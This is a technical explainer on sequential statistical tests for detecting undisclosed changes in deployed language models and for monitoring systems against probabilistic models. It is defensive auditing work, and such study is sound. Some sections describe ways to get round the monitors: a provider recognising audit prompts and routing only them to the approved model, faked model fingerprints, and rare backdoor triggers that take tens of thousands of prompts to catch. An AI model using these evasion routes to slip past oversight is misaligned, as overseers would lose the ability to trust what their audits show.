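A monitor's findings about a model's answers hold only while the same model keeps answering. Providers change models on purpose, and they can also introduce faults by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

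Suppose a regulator has approved a chatbot after months of testing and can now reach it only through its endpoint. Repeating all the tests every week would be too expensive, so the regulator's auditor wants a cheaper way to test the null hypothesis that the deployed version still behaves like the approved one. The test should run for as long as the chatbot is in use, with a small risk of ever raising a false alarm.

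### A bet on the difference

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, treat this as a betting problem. The auditor sends each prompt to both versions, and a program scores both answers between 0 and 1, for toxicity, say. A small neural network $\phi$ converts each score into a number between −½ and ½. Each prompt then multiplies the auditor's wealth by

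$$\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}},$$

where $b$ is the score of the approved version's answer and $b'$ that of the deployed version's. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the size of change that the auditor is willing to accept, and it is 0 if she accepts none. She raises the alarm when her wealth reaches $1/\alpha$. After each batch of prompts, the network trains on all the scores so far, with the aim of making wealth grow as fast as possible, and then sets the bets for the next batch.

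Suppose, for example, that the only scores are 0 (clean) and 1 (toxic), and the network has learned to convert them to 0.2 and −0.2. With zero tolerance, wealth is multiplied by 1.4 when the approved version gives a clean answer to a prompt and the deployed version gives a toxic one. It is multiplied by 0.6 in the reverse case and stays the same when both answers have the same score. If both versions give toxic answers equally often, the two kinds of disagreement are equally common, so the average multiplier is 1.

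The same argument applies to any network and any range of scores. The network is fixed before the next prompt arrives, so its average output is the same for both versions if they have the same distribution of scores. A badly trained network, like a badly chosen stake, can only delay or prevent detection. The limits of ±½ keep the payoffs from going negative.

A tolerance requires a measure of how far apart the versions are. Richter and colleagues use the largest average gain that any permitted network could achieve,

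$$D=\sup_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi(b)-\phi(b')\bigr],$$

and call it the neural net distance. For scores of 0 and 1, it is almost exactly the difference between the two toxicity rates if the network can use nearly the full range of values. If $D$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the average payoff is at most $(1+\varepsilon)/e^{\varepsilon}$. This is never more than 1, because $e^{\varepsilon}\ge1+\varepsilon$, so the bet is still fair and Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm to $\alpha$.

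### Changes the test can't see

The bettor sees only the scores. If an update ruins the chatbot's arithmetic, its toxicity scores may stay exactly as they were.

The auditor will also miss some changes in toxicity, because the average payoff depends only on how often each version gets each score overall, even though both versions answer the same prompts. Suppose an update removes toxic answers about religion and adds the same number of toxic answers about politics. The distance is then zero, and more sampling will not reveal the change. An auditor who cares about topics could run a separate bet for each one. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) describes earlier work on merging such bets into one valid test, and notes that this work lacked explicit bounds on the average time to an alarm. Simply averaging the bets would delay the alarm for a fault in one topic, just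 as averaging over a grid of stakes delays it.

Richter and colleagues name backdoors as another limitation. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Since no payoff can exceed 2, a change that affects a share $r$ of prompts adds at most $r\log2$ to log-wealth per prompt on average. At $\alpha=0.05$, detection therefore takes at least

$$\frac{\log 20}{r\log 2}\approx\frac{4.3}{r}$$

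prompts on average. For a trigger that occurs in one of 10,000 prompts, that is 43,000 prompts even if the bettor knows exactly what to bet on.

### What the experiments found

Richter and colleagues first tested for any change in toxicity, with $\varepsilon=0$ and $\alpha=0.05$. They used versions of Llama3-8B, Gemma and Mistral, small open-weight models from around early 2024. To remove the models' safety training, they trained each one further on 50,000 instructions paired with unsafe answers, and kept ten checkpoints (saved versions) per model. The original and further-trained versions then continued the same openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset made to provoke toxic text. Perspective API, an automatic rating tool, scored the continuations for toxicity. The researchers updated the bettor's network after every 100 prompts.

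The table includes these results and those of later experiments with a tolerance.

| Comparison | Tolerance | Runs | Prompts per run | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B and its least changed unsafe checkpoints, toxicity | 0 | 48 per checkpoint | 2,000 | almost 80% |
| Each model and itself, toxicity | 0 | 24 per model | 4,000 | below 5% |
| Llama3-8B and five versions trained on other tasks, toxicity | lowest values tried | 24 per version | 4,000 | 100% |
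| Llama3-8B and Aya-23-8B, translation | 0.0072 | 32 | 100 | nearly all |
| Llama3-70B and Aya-23-35B, translation | 0.0604 | 10 | 600 | none |

The alarm went off after fewer prompts for checkpoints further from the original. About 20% of runs with the closest checkpoints were still undecided after 2,000 prompts, but a real auditor could have continued them.

The experiments are consistent with the 5% limit on false alarms but include too few runs to confirm it, so the limit depends on the proof. One alarm in 24 runs is a rate of 4.2%, and a test with a true false-alarm rate of 12% would have a 5% chance of producing no alarms in 24 runs. The team also compared each of the ten unsafe Llama3 checkpoints with itself. Nine produced no alarms, and the tenth produced alarms in two of 24 runs (8%).

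A comparison with an ordinary test is also weaker evidence than it appears. Richter and colleagues applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test for a difference between two distributions, after every 25 prompts up to 4,000. It raised false alarms in four of 72 runs, while the betting test raised one. Given Pocock's figures, one would expect testing 160 times per run to produce far more than four. The number may be low because both samples came from the same prompts. The two versions tend to respond similarly to the same prompt, so their samples differ less than the independent samples that the ordinary test assumes.

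The fairness of the bet doesn't depend on the model's age or capability. The detection rates above come from small models that the researchers deliberately changed, and the rates can differ for other models.

### Choosing the tolerance

With a tolerance of zero, the auditor will eventually get an alarm for any difference in the scores, even a harmless one. Richter and colleagues suggest setting the tolerance to the measured effect of a change that one considers harmless. For toxicity, they compared Llama3-8B with itself under different sampling settings, such as a higher temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, and estimated a distance of 0.0038.

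They then trained a version of Llama3-8B on each of five groups of unrelated tasks. All five versions became more toxic, and the test detected each one at low tolerances. The most toxic version had been trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences. An auditor who tested only updates that look dangerous would have missed it, even though it was further from the original than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

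As the tolerance approached the estimated distance for each version, the detection rate fell. For one version, three of 24 runs still raised an alarm at tolerances where the null hypothesis should have been true. If the real false-alarm rate were 5%, three or more alarms would occur about 12% of the time. (The paper's figure of 8.6% is the probability of exactly three.)

The translation experiments show how much the results depend on the reference change. They used BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation, and the "harmless" change was to add worked examples to the prompt. For Llama3-8B, this raised the average score only from 0.168 to 0.177, which gave a tolerance of 0.0072. Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that scored 0.297, easily exceeded that tolerance. For Llama3-70B, the worked examples raised the average score from 0.079 to 0.121, which gave a tolerance of 0.0604.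 Aya-23-35B never set off an alarm, even though its score of 0.123 was over 50% higher than Llama3-70B's score without examples.

Tolerance also reduces detection power more than the paper's theory suggests. Dividing by $e^\varepsilon$ subtracts $\varepsilon$ from the bettor's log-wealth at every prompt, however little she stakes. Suppose toxic answers rise from 10% to 20%, and the two versions' answers are independent. With the network values of ±0.2 from the earlier example, wealth is multiplied by 1.4 on 18% of prompts and by 0.6 on 8%. Before $\varepsilon$ is subtracted, log-wealth grows by an average of 0.0197 per prompt, which is about the most that any network can achieve here. The alarm comes after about 150 prompts if $\varepsilon=0$ and about 310 if $\varepsilon=0.01$. If $\varepsilon=0.02$, wealth shrinks in the long run and the alarm will probably never come, although the distance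 between the versions is about 0.1, five times the tolerance.

Richter and colleagues prove that their test has power one, but only on the assumption that the network ends up gaining more than $\varepsilon$ in log-wealth per prompt. In this example, no network can. A bettor could avoid the problem by paying for the tolerance in proportion to her stake $c$, with the payoff

$$1+c\,\bigl(\phi(b)-\phi(b')-\varepsilon\bigr).$$

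This payoff is the earlier one for bounded scores with $\varepsilon$ in place of the limit $m$, and it is fair for the same reason. With network values near ±½, a stake of about 0.3 and a tolerance of 0.02, a test using it would detect the rise from 10% to 20% after about 235 prompts.

The problem hardly shows in the experiments, probably because of how the researchers estimated distances. They used the geometric mean of the payoffs, which reflects how fast wealth grows. Their tolerances are therefore closer to growth rates than to distances, and 0.0038 should not be read as a difference of 0.38 percentage points. The estimates also depend on the amount of training data. For the more heavily changed checkpoints, the estimates kept rising until the network had seen the whole set of prompts.

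A tolerance is easier to defend when it is in plain units. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, score a prompt 1 if only the new version answers it correctly, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the change in accuracy. With a tolerance of two percentage points, a change counts as an improvement above +2, a decline below −2, and negligible in between. Their method, SOLD, runs four bets, one in each direction at each of the two boundaries, and a bet succeeds once its wealth reaches $2/\alpha$. SOLD declares a change negligible when two bets succeed, one against an improvement beyond the tolerance and one against a decline beyond it. Richter's test can't reach this verdict, so if it raises no alarm in 4,000 prompts, the auditor still can't claim that the versions are the same.

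SOLD gets its correct answers from human labels and uses a second model as a judge to decide which prompts are worth labelling. On updates of language models evaluated on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult questions, it needed fewer labels than every other method Zhou and colleagues tried. One of those methods, which chooses prompts to minimise the variance of the estimate, needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. It rarely labels prompts on which the judge is confident, so the bettor has to keep all her stakes small, as with rarely asked benchmark questions.

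### Undisclosed changes at commercial endpoints

The tests described so far need two complete answers to every prompt. Timothée Chauvin and his co-authors developed two much cheaper methods that use only the first token of the answer to a very short prompt. Log-probability tracking sends the letter "x" and records the probabilities that the model assigned to the likeliest first tokens. This requires an endpoint that returns those probabilities. Of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, 23% did. B3IT needs only the text of the answer. It uses prompts for which the likeliest first tokens were tied, called border inputs, and checks whether they are still tied.

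| | Log-probability tracking | B3IT |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints monitored | 189 | 53 |
| Period | over 4 months | 23 days |
| Frequency of checks | hourly | daily |
| Suspected changes | 37, at 29 endpoints | 8, at 8 endpoints |
| Yearly cost of hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices | $0.14 | $2.20 |

For comparison, an earlier project that ran benchmarks on five models four times a day cost $5 a day, and its developer gave up after 40 days. In tests with controlled changes to open-weight models, both cheap methods could often detect a single step of additional training.

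It is harder to establish whether the suspected changes were real. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that the team asked four providers about suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and two said they couldn't share details. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download the original. One of the eight changes B3IT found has a public explanation. In January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin points out that Together AI had announced the switch, but that a program calling the old name would simply have started getting answers from the new model. He doesn't object to small changes as long as providers disclose them.

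Neither method has a proven false-alarm rate under repeated checking. The statistical test behind log-probability tracking is valid for one comparison with a fixed sample size. Every hour, the live monitor compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them, for a total of roughly 375,000 comparisons across all endpoints. A test at the 5% level would have raised about 19,000 alarms even if nothing had changed. The team therefore required a jump of at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average, as well as a minimum size. Such a jump would be very rare in well-behaved data, but for an arbitrary distribution it can still occur about once in 145 comparisons.

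B3IT's basic rule raises an alarm if a token appears in the reference sample but not in the new one, or vice versa. The published error bound covers a single check. If two tokens are exactly tied, three new samples from an unchanged model will all show the same token a quarter of the time, causing a false alarm each time. For live monitoring, the researchers averaged the differences over five border inputs and counted a change only if the average stayed low for at least four days and then high for just as long. This probably removes most false alarms, but the paper gives no error rate for it.

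A betting version would be possible. Take five border inputs, each with two equally likely tokens, and a bettor who spreads her money evenly over all possible rates, as in the earlier examples. Three identical tokens double her wealth on that input, and any other result loses her a third of it. If a change has broken all five ties and each input returns three identical tokens, her wealth reaches $2^5=32$ on the first day. That is enough for an alarm at $\alpha=0.05$ that stays valid however long she had planned to monitor. However, she has to know the original probabilities, and fifty reference samples estimate a rate near one half only to within about 14 percentage points. The ties also arise partly from random variation on the provider's servers, so they may shift with the load.

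A provider may also send only some requests to another model, which Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) call dilution in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* For the betting test, if 30% of requests go to the substitute, the distance is 30% of what it would be for a complete replacement. Halving a small distance roughly quadruples the detection time, so detecting this dilution would take about eleven times as long as detecting a complete replacement.

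Zhang and colleagues' own method, IRIS, prompts an endpoint for random digits or coin tosses. Language models' answers to such prompts are not truly random, and their biases differ from model to model, so the answers can be used to identify the model. In tests on distinguishable pairs of models available through OpenRouter, IRIS detected 30% dilution in 85% of cases on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. The number of queries is calculated in advance, and the result is evaluated once. With independent weekly audits at that false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year would be 59%.

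IRIS also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to real differences in numerical precision and low-level software. With a tolerance of zero, an auditor who approved a model at one provider should therefore expect an alarm at nearly every other provider.

### When the approved version is gone

Richter's test needs fresh answers from the approved version for as long as the audit lasts. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tried to repeat an audit after one year. The original audit, in September 2025, asked four commercial models to judge start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. By September 2026, the providers had retired two of the models, and a third was no longer available through the same access route. The fourth still answered under its old name, but its preference for founders from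 elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. Providers had promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes, but did not keep to this in either of the two cases Facchini could check. New York City, meanwhile, accepts a bias audit of hiring software as evidence for up to a year.

An auditor can store answers while the approved version is still available. She may use each stored answer only once, one per prompt, because reusing them would make the bet unfair. Suppose the approved version gives toxic answers 5% of the time, but 14 of 200 stored answers (7%) happen to be toxic. If the auditor keeps comparing new answers with these 200, the network will eventually detect the gap between 7% and 5%, and she will raise an alarm even though the model hasn't changed.

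Alternatively, she can use the stored answers to compute an upper limit on the baseline toxicity rate and test whether the deployed version exceeds it. If she allocates half of her 5% error probability to the uncertainty in the stored sample, 14 toxic answers out of 200 are compatible with a rate of up to about 11.5%. She can keep betting against 11.5% indefinitely without collecting more baseline answers. But a rise from 5% to 10% would stay below the limit, so the small stored sample would keep her from detecting it however long she monitored.

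### A provider that recognises the audit

These guarantees cover only the answers to the auditor's prompts. If a provider recognises those prompts and sends only them to the approved model, the null hypothesis is true for everything the auditor sees. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes this as possible but risky for the provider, because inconsistencies could show up elsewhere and being caught would damage its reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Providers can also block a method unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which ruled out requests for a single token.

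The cheapest probes are the easiest to recognise, since few customers send the letter "x" every hour or ask for the same meaningless token three times. Fingerprints can also be faked, and Zhang and colleagues cite work in which researchers trained a weaker model to pass as another in such audits. Richter's test works with any prompts that a program can score, so an auditor could take them from real customer conversations and send them through ordinary accounts. Even if the provider recognises 80% of these prompts, the test can still raise an alarm, though the distance falls to a fifth and a small change takes about 25 times as long to detect.

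## Benchmark tests of observed behaviour against a stated model

Engineers often have no approved earlier version of a robot or network protocol to compare it with, so they show it is safe by writing a probabilistic model of it and proving that the model rarely reaches a dangerous state. This argument assumes that the system behaves like the model. A monitor can test that assumption while the system runs by checking each step against the model's probabilities, without access to the system's internals.

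Most of these models are Markov chains or Markov decision processes. A Markov chain is a set of states in which the probabilities of moving to each next state are fixed and depend only on the current state. In a Markov decision process, these probabilities also depend on an action chosen at each step.

The earlier fair-bet example of an agent on a line of cells shows how much a result can depend on the model. Suppose the agent is a robot in a corridor of 100 cells, with stairs at the right-hand end, 50 cells away. It picks left or right at random. In the model, a move succeeds with probability 75% and otherwise takes the robot one cell the opposite way, so the robot has no tendency to drift. Its chance of reaching the stairs within 200 moves is about 1 in 2,400. In reality, a wind blows to the right, so moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left only 55%. The robot then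 goes right on 70% of its moves, and its chance of reaching the stairs within 200 moves is about 99%, even though the proof of the lower figure was correct for the model.

### Searching for parameters that fit

*ModelGuard* (Carpenter, Ivanov and colleagues, 2021), an early tool for such checks, works with models that contain no probabilities. Each model computes outputs from known inputs and unknown parameters, such as a car's position and heading. The tool only has to run the model, which may be a neural network. A trace (a record of the real system's inputs and outputs) counts as consistent with the model if some choice of parameters reproduces the outputs to within a permitted error $\varepsilon$.

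The search picks parameters at random, runs the model and compares the result with the trace. If the largest error is at most $\varepsilon$, the trace is consistent and the search ends. If the error $e$ is larger, the tool can rule out more than the one point it tried, because the model has to be Lipschitz-continuous: there is a known constant $L$ such that moving the parameters by a distance $d$ changes the outputs by at most $Ld$. No parameters closer than

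$$\frac{e-\varepsilon}{L}$$

can fit the trace either. The tool keeps sampling and reports what share of the parameter space it has ruled out.

A verdict of "consistent" therefore tends to come quickly, because it needs only one fitting set of parameters, while "inconsistent" requires ruling out the whole parameter space. For a model racing car, $L$ is 64 and the permitted error is about 0.195. A guess that misses by 0.5 rules out a cube with sides of about 0.0095, and filling the car's parameter space would take at least 54 million such cubes. At 11 microseconds per guess, that would take more than nine minutes.

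| Case study | Parameters | Traces | Labelled consistent | Average share ruled out for the rest | Time per guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car on a steep hill | 2 | 40 | 20 | over 90% | 2 µs |
| Simulated underwater vehicle | 4 | 36 | 21 | over 80% | 5 µs |
| Model racing car, real sensor data | 3 | 88 | 55 | about 60% | 11 µs |

The underwater vehicle had a damaged fin in 18 of its 36 runs, so at least three of the runs with a damaged fin were consistent with the model. "Consistent" means only that the model could have produced the trace.

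That verdict can't be wrong, whenever the search stops, because the fitting parameters are themselves the proof. The guarantee for "inconsistent" is weaker. Computing the ruled-out share exactly would mean comparing every neighbourhood with every other, so ModelGuard reports a lower bound, which is too high with probability at most $\delta$, a risk set by the user. The proof holds for one number of guesses, fixed beforehand. Carpenter and colleagues call the tool an "anytime" algorithm, but in the computer scientist's sense that it always has an answer ready. Someone who stops as soon as the share passes 90% is in the same position as the shop owner who keeps recomputing an ordinary interval. (The formula for the bound, as printed, also divides by zero. A slightly larger allowance for sampling error repairs it.)

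Confidently judging a trace inconsistent with the model takes too long for live use, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest treating a trace as suspicious if no fit is found quickly. In their case studies, finding a fit usually took less than half a second. They replayed four drives of the racing car, two of which ended with the car hitting a wall. An alarm set to go off when more than two thirds of the traces from the last second looked inconsistent would have come three seconds before the crash. This illustration is promising, but the threshold was hypothetical and nobody measured how often the alarm would go off on safe drives.

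### Scoring the model's predictions

If the stated model is probabilistic, almost any trace is possible under it, so the monitor has to measure how well the model predicts. Henzinger and colleagues call this "alignment", a term unrelated to human values in their paper. At each step, their monitor takes the model's probabilities for the next state, observes the actual next state, and scores the prediction. It then updates a confidence sequence for the average of the expected scores up to that step.

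One of their two scoring rules is the Brier score,

$$\ell(\hat y,x)=\sum_{x'}\bigl(\hat y(x')-\mathbb{1}[x'=x]\bigr)^2,$$

where $\hat y(x')$ is the predicted probability of state $x'$ and $x$ is the state that occurred. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[x'=x]$ is 1 for that state and 0 for all others. The score runs from 0 for a perfect prediction to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong state. It is also "proper", which means that no forecast has a lower expected score than the true probabilities.

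On its first step in the corridor, the robot chooses right and moves right, which had a predicted probability of 75%. The score is $(0.75-1)^2+0.25^2=0.125$. On the second step it chooses left but slips to the right, which had a predicted probability of 25%. The score is $0.75^2+(0.25-1)^2=1.125$, which brings the average to 0.625. With $\alpha=0.05$ and the corrected form of the stitched width, the interval is 0.125 ± 22.6 after the first step and 0.625 ± 11.4 after the second. Neither interval is informative yet, because the score always lies between 0 and 2. After 1,000 steps of a system that matches the model, the half-width is about 0.08.

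Even a perfect model would have an expected score of 0.375 here, because the robot's slips are random. For a system with fewer slips, 0.375 would be a bad score. Interpreting the score requires a reference, such as the 0.5 from giving both neighbouring cells equal probability.

The differential monitor has a built-in reference because it scores two models on the same observations. It tracks the average difference between their scores and gives a verdict once the interval for that difference excludes zero. Henzinger and colleagues tested it on eight Markov chains from the benchmark suite of PRISM, a program for checking probabilistic models. They corrupted each chain in two ways and measured how many observations the monitor needed to give a verdict favouring the true chain over the corrupted one, averaged over five runs of at most 1,000 steps. The table also gives each chain's number of states,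 as listed by Kurečka and colleagues.

| Chain | States | Against random noise | Against inverted probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 4 | undecided | 29 |
| Quantiles | 4 | undecided | 40 |
| Die | 13 | undecided | 31 |
| Leader (3,5) | 273 | 85 | 34 |
| Brp (16,2) | 677 | 71 | 39 |
| Crowds (4,3) | 726 | 105 | 46 |
| Nand (5,2) | 1,728 | 84 | 43 |
| Crowds (5,5) | 8,607 | 99 | 52 |

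These verdicts are quick, but most of the corruptions are drastic. To keep the chains from getting stuck, the researchers gave every state a 1% chance of returning to the start. Inverting the probabilities makes that rare return the most likely transition in most states, so nearly every observation contradicts the inverted model. The verdicts come almost as early as possible, because at $\alpha=0.05$ the width formula can't separate two models before the 23rd observation, however different they are.

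The noise changes each probability by at most 0.05, but it applies to every pair of states, including impossible transitions, so it adds up in large chains. In a chain with 677 states, it adds about 8.5 to a row of probabilities that should sum to 1. After rescaling, the real transitions keep only about a tenth of the probability. In the largest chain, the monitor could not distinguish the noisy model from uniform guessing within 1,000 steps. The noise was mild only in the three undecided chains, so they are probably the best guide to how the monitor handles a small error in a model.

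Speed is not a problem. With a million possible next values, one update took about 260 microseconds on a laptop processor, compared with about 200 for ten values. (That test used an artificial bell-shaped distribution, as none of the eight chains is anywhere near that large.)

Henzinger and colleagues also describe a weighted monitor for cases in which some errors matter more than others. In one toy example, the model gives a 90% chance of staying safe because it assumes the system never leaves a certain group of states. The real system occasionally does leave that group, and will eventually become unsafe. With a large weight on such exits, the monitor detected the mismatch earlier. In another example, about bank loans, the model was wrong only in states that did not affect the question, and the weighted monitor correctly did not flag a mismatch. However, its intervals narrow more slowly,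 and the user has to choose the weights by hand.

### Errors that cancel in the average

For the robot in the corridor, the average score is useless as a warning. When the robot chooses right, its moves succeed more often than the model predicts, and the expected Brier score is

$$0.95\times0.125+0.05\times1.125=0.175.$$

When the robot chooses left, its moves succeed less often, and the expected score is 0.575. It chooses each direction half the time, so the average score is 0.375, the same as it would be without wind. However long the monitor ran, its interval would settle on the value for a perfect model, even though the robot goes down the stairs.

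Kurečka and colleagues use the same windy line example to raise this objection. A scoring rule of this kind depends only on the probability the model assigned to the outcome, not on which outcome occurred. Even a systematic error can therefore be undetectable from the scores if it affects only the direction of travel.

The monitors in *Alignment Monitoring* estimate how well a model predicts on average, and don't test whether the system conforms to it. Henzinger and colleagues start from the position that all models are wrong and that a useful one predicts well. By that standard the interval around 0.375 is correct, but it isn't evidence that the model's safety proof still applies.

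The other versions of the monitor can detect the wind, but only if an engineer already suspects it. Scoring only moves to the right would give an average of 0.175 instead of 0.375. If the engineer supplied a model with the right amount of wind, the differential monitor would identify it as the better model after roughly 1,300 steps, but the robot needs only about 125 steps to reach the stairs.

### Betting on particular outcomes

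A bettor can put money directly on "right". Kurečka and colleagues first loosen the model, because a model learned from limited data is almost certainly slightly wrong, and a monitor that rejected it for such a small error would be useless. The loosened model permits a set of probabilities for the next state, which they call the uncertainty set. In the corridor, this is the earlier range of 65% to 85% for a successful move.

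The earlier bet, with payoffs of 1.1 and 0.4, is fair for this whole range. If the robot always chose right in the wind, the bettor's log-wealth would grow by

$$0.95\log1.1+0.05\log0.4\approx0.045$$

per step, and she would reach 20 after about 67 steps.

To make the best bet for a given suspicion, the bettor writes down the probabilities she suspects, finds the closest member of the uncertainty set, and uses the ratio of the first to the second as her payoffs. Closest here means smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily two distributions can be told apart from data. If she suspects 95% for moves to the right, the closest permitted value is 85%. Her payoffs are then 0.95/0.85, or 1.12, for success and 0.05/0.15, or 0.33, for failure, and on these moves alone the alarm would come after about 59 steps. For moves to the left she suspects 55%, the closest permitted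 value is 65%, and the payoffs are 0.85 for success and 1.29 for failure. Both bets favour the cell on the right, so they don't cancel out. If the robot chose at random, the alarm would come after about 83 steps on average, usually before the robot reached the stairs.

If the distribution the bettor suspects lies inside the uncertainty set, the ratio is 1 for every outcome and she bets nothing. A simpler method is to shrink any payoffs until they are fair, but then she keeps betting, and losing, where the model is right.

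A real monitor has no advance knowledge of the wind. Kurečka and colleagues therefore use many bettors at once, in what they call a mixture of linear monitors. The user chooses a few features that describe each possible next state, such as the probability the model gives it and its position in the corridor. Each bettor has a fixed list of numbers $\theta$, one per feature, and gives state $x$ the weight

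$$w_x=\exp(\varphi_x\cdot\theta),$$

where $\varphi_x$ holds the features of $x$. A positive number for position, for instance, puts more weight on cells further to the right. After rescaling, the weights serve as the bettor's suspicion, and the recipe turns them into a fair bet. The program draws 300 such lists at random, divides the starting money equally, and raises the alarm when the total reaches $1/\alpha$.

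As with the earlier grid of stakes, splitting the money has only a small effect, since the log of the total wealth is at most $\log300\approx5.7$ below the best bettor's log-wealth. For an idealised version with infinitely many bettors, the paper proves that the gap in log-wealth to any fixed bettor grows at most logarithmically with time.

How fast the monitor learns depends on the choice of features. In one comparison, the line has 13 cells and the agent chooses left 90% of the time, so the errors no longer cancel and every monitor can detect the wind.

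| What the bets depend on | Average steps to the alarm |
|---|---|
| The true probabilities, known in advance | 130 |
| The model's prediction and the position | 350 |
| A score of the prediction | 1,200 |
| Separate estimates for every cell and action | 2,100 |

The monitor with separate estimates has to estimate the same wind again in each cell. It can in principle detect any departure from the model, but it needs many visits to every state.

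### Results on 925 test cases

Kurečka and colleagues ran these monitors on 925 combinations of a system and a model. The 23 environments were 18 Markov chains from the PRISM families, the largest with almost 19 million states, and five windy grids. In most cases they corrupted the model in one of nine ways, and in many they also widened its probabilities into ranges. Each case had 300 runs of 10,000 steps, with $\alpha=0.05$.

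In 148 cases the model was correct, or its ranges contained the true values, so any alarm was false. In each case, fewer than 5% of runs raised an alarm. If the true false-alarm rates had been close to 5%, the observed rates would have exceeded 5% in many cases by chance, so the monitors are probably more cautious than they need to be.

The researchers measured detection only on the runs in which a bettor who knew the true probabilities raised the alarm, about 210,000. The mixture, using only features of the model's predictions, missed 5.0% of these. A monitor adapted from the scoring rules of Henzinger and colleagues missed 15.8%, and the monitor with separate estimates missed 21.5%. In more than half of the runs, however, the mixture and the monitor it was compared with raised the alarm at the same step or both failed to raise it. Many of the corruptions are the drastic ones from the earlier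 benchmark, which almost any monitor will catch.

The grids are harder, because the wind is mild and the agent moves at random. When the mixture could use the agent's position, it detected the wind in nearly twice as many runs as when it could not, three times as many as the scoring monitor, and 5.6 times as many as the monitor with separate estimates. When both monitors in a comparison raised an alarm, the mixture that used position was typically about three times faster or more.

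The researchers knew there was a steady wind, and position is a very convenient feature for detecting one. If the wind instead blew right in the left half of the corridor and left in the right half, this monitor would miss the fault, just as the average score missed the steady wind. With these features, a bettor's preference for the cell on the right is the same everywhere, so her gains in one half would be lost in the other. Separate estimates for each cell would eventually detect the fault. A cautious engineer could split the starting money between the two monitors.

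### Where the permitted ranges come from

If the 65% and the 85% can't be derived from the design, the usual way to obtain them is statistical model checking, which samples the system. A program takes a batch of steps, computes a confidence interval for each transition probability, and works out the lowest and highest chance of reaching the goal that those intervals allow. If the gap between the two is too wide, it collects more samples and repeats the calculation.

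The problem of repeated looks arises again here, because the program stops when the intervals look good enough. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found that most published methods use the full error probability on every repetition, which invalidates their proofs. One earlier method divided the error probability among the repetitions, but made each share smaller than the last by a constant factor. If the shares halve each time and the program checks after every 100 samples, Hoeffding's interval never gets narrower than about ±0.059, because the shrinking shares cancel the benefit of the extra data.

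Kueffner and colleagues instead divide the error probability once among all state-action pairs and run a confidence sequence for each pair. The program can then update its bounds after every sample and stop at any time. They also noticed that the calculation needs only the average value of the next state, not the individual probabilities, so one of their tests bounds that average directly. A state's value here is the chance of reaching the goal from it. They report needing 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best tool.

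Their method assumes that the probabilities for each state and action stay fixed while the program learns, whereas the betting monitors allow any drift within the permitted ranges. The program must also be given the set of possible transitions, or at least a lower bound on their probabilities, because no finite number of observations can show that an unobserved transition is impossible.

Ranges learned in this way can serve as the uncertainty sets of a betting monitor, but the error probabilities add up. If the probability that all the ranges contain their true values is 95%, and the monitor runs at $\alpha=0.05$, the chance that it ever raises an alarm about an unchanged system is at most 10%.

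### Testing only what the proof needs

A betting monitor can raise an alarm about a departure that doesn't affect safety, such as one in a part of the corridor far from the stairs. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) test only the condition the proof depends on. Many proofs about random systems use a certificate, a number computed from the current state that must fall by some minimum amount on average at each step. If it does, the system is certain to reach its target, or has whatever other property the proof claims.

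In their example, a robot starts 10 units from its target. At each step it either moves 0.01 units forward, with probability 75%, or slips 0.01 units back, with probability 25%, so its distance falls by 0.005 units per step on average. Between distances 7 and 3 the ground slopes, which makes the robot slip more often than the model assumes. The monitor bets on slips just as the shop's bettor did on contradictions, with a limit of 25% instead of 5%.

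Suppose the chance of a slip on the slope rises to 35%. With the ideal stake, the alarm would come after about 120 steps on the slope, but the robot would still gain 0.003 per step there and will reach its target. The alarm is correct because the certificate required a gain of 0.005 per step, but it only means that this proof no longer applies.

The robot also takes about 600 steps to reach the slope, and a bettor who bet on slips the whole way would arrive with little money left. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore let the monitor open new accounts as it goes, and choose stakes that give more weight to recent observations and to those from nearby states. The limit on false alarms still covers the whole run, and in their benchmarks these stakes made faults confined to one region easier to detect.

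## Error rates of deployed models when labels are scarce

Someone usually has to find the right answer before a deployed chatbot's or image classifier's output can be scored, whereas a monitor can detect immediately whether a robot's move succeeded. These true labels cost money and often arrive late. Meanwhile, the inputs change, because customers ask about new products or a camera lens gets dirty, and many of these changes are harmless. Some tests, such as conformal test martingales, can raise an alarm at any change in the data. The monitors described here should raise one only if the error rate has risen by more than the operator will accept.

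Researchers have studied these monitors mostly by replay. They feed a labeled dataset to a model piece by piece, introduce a shift, and count the steps until the monitor raises an alarm.

### One bound before deployment, another after it

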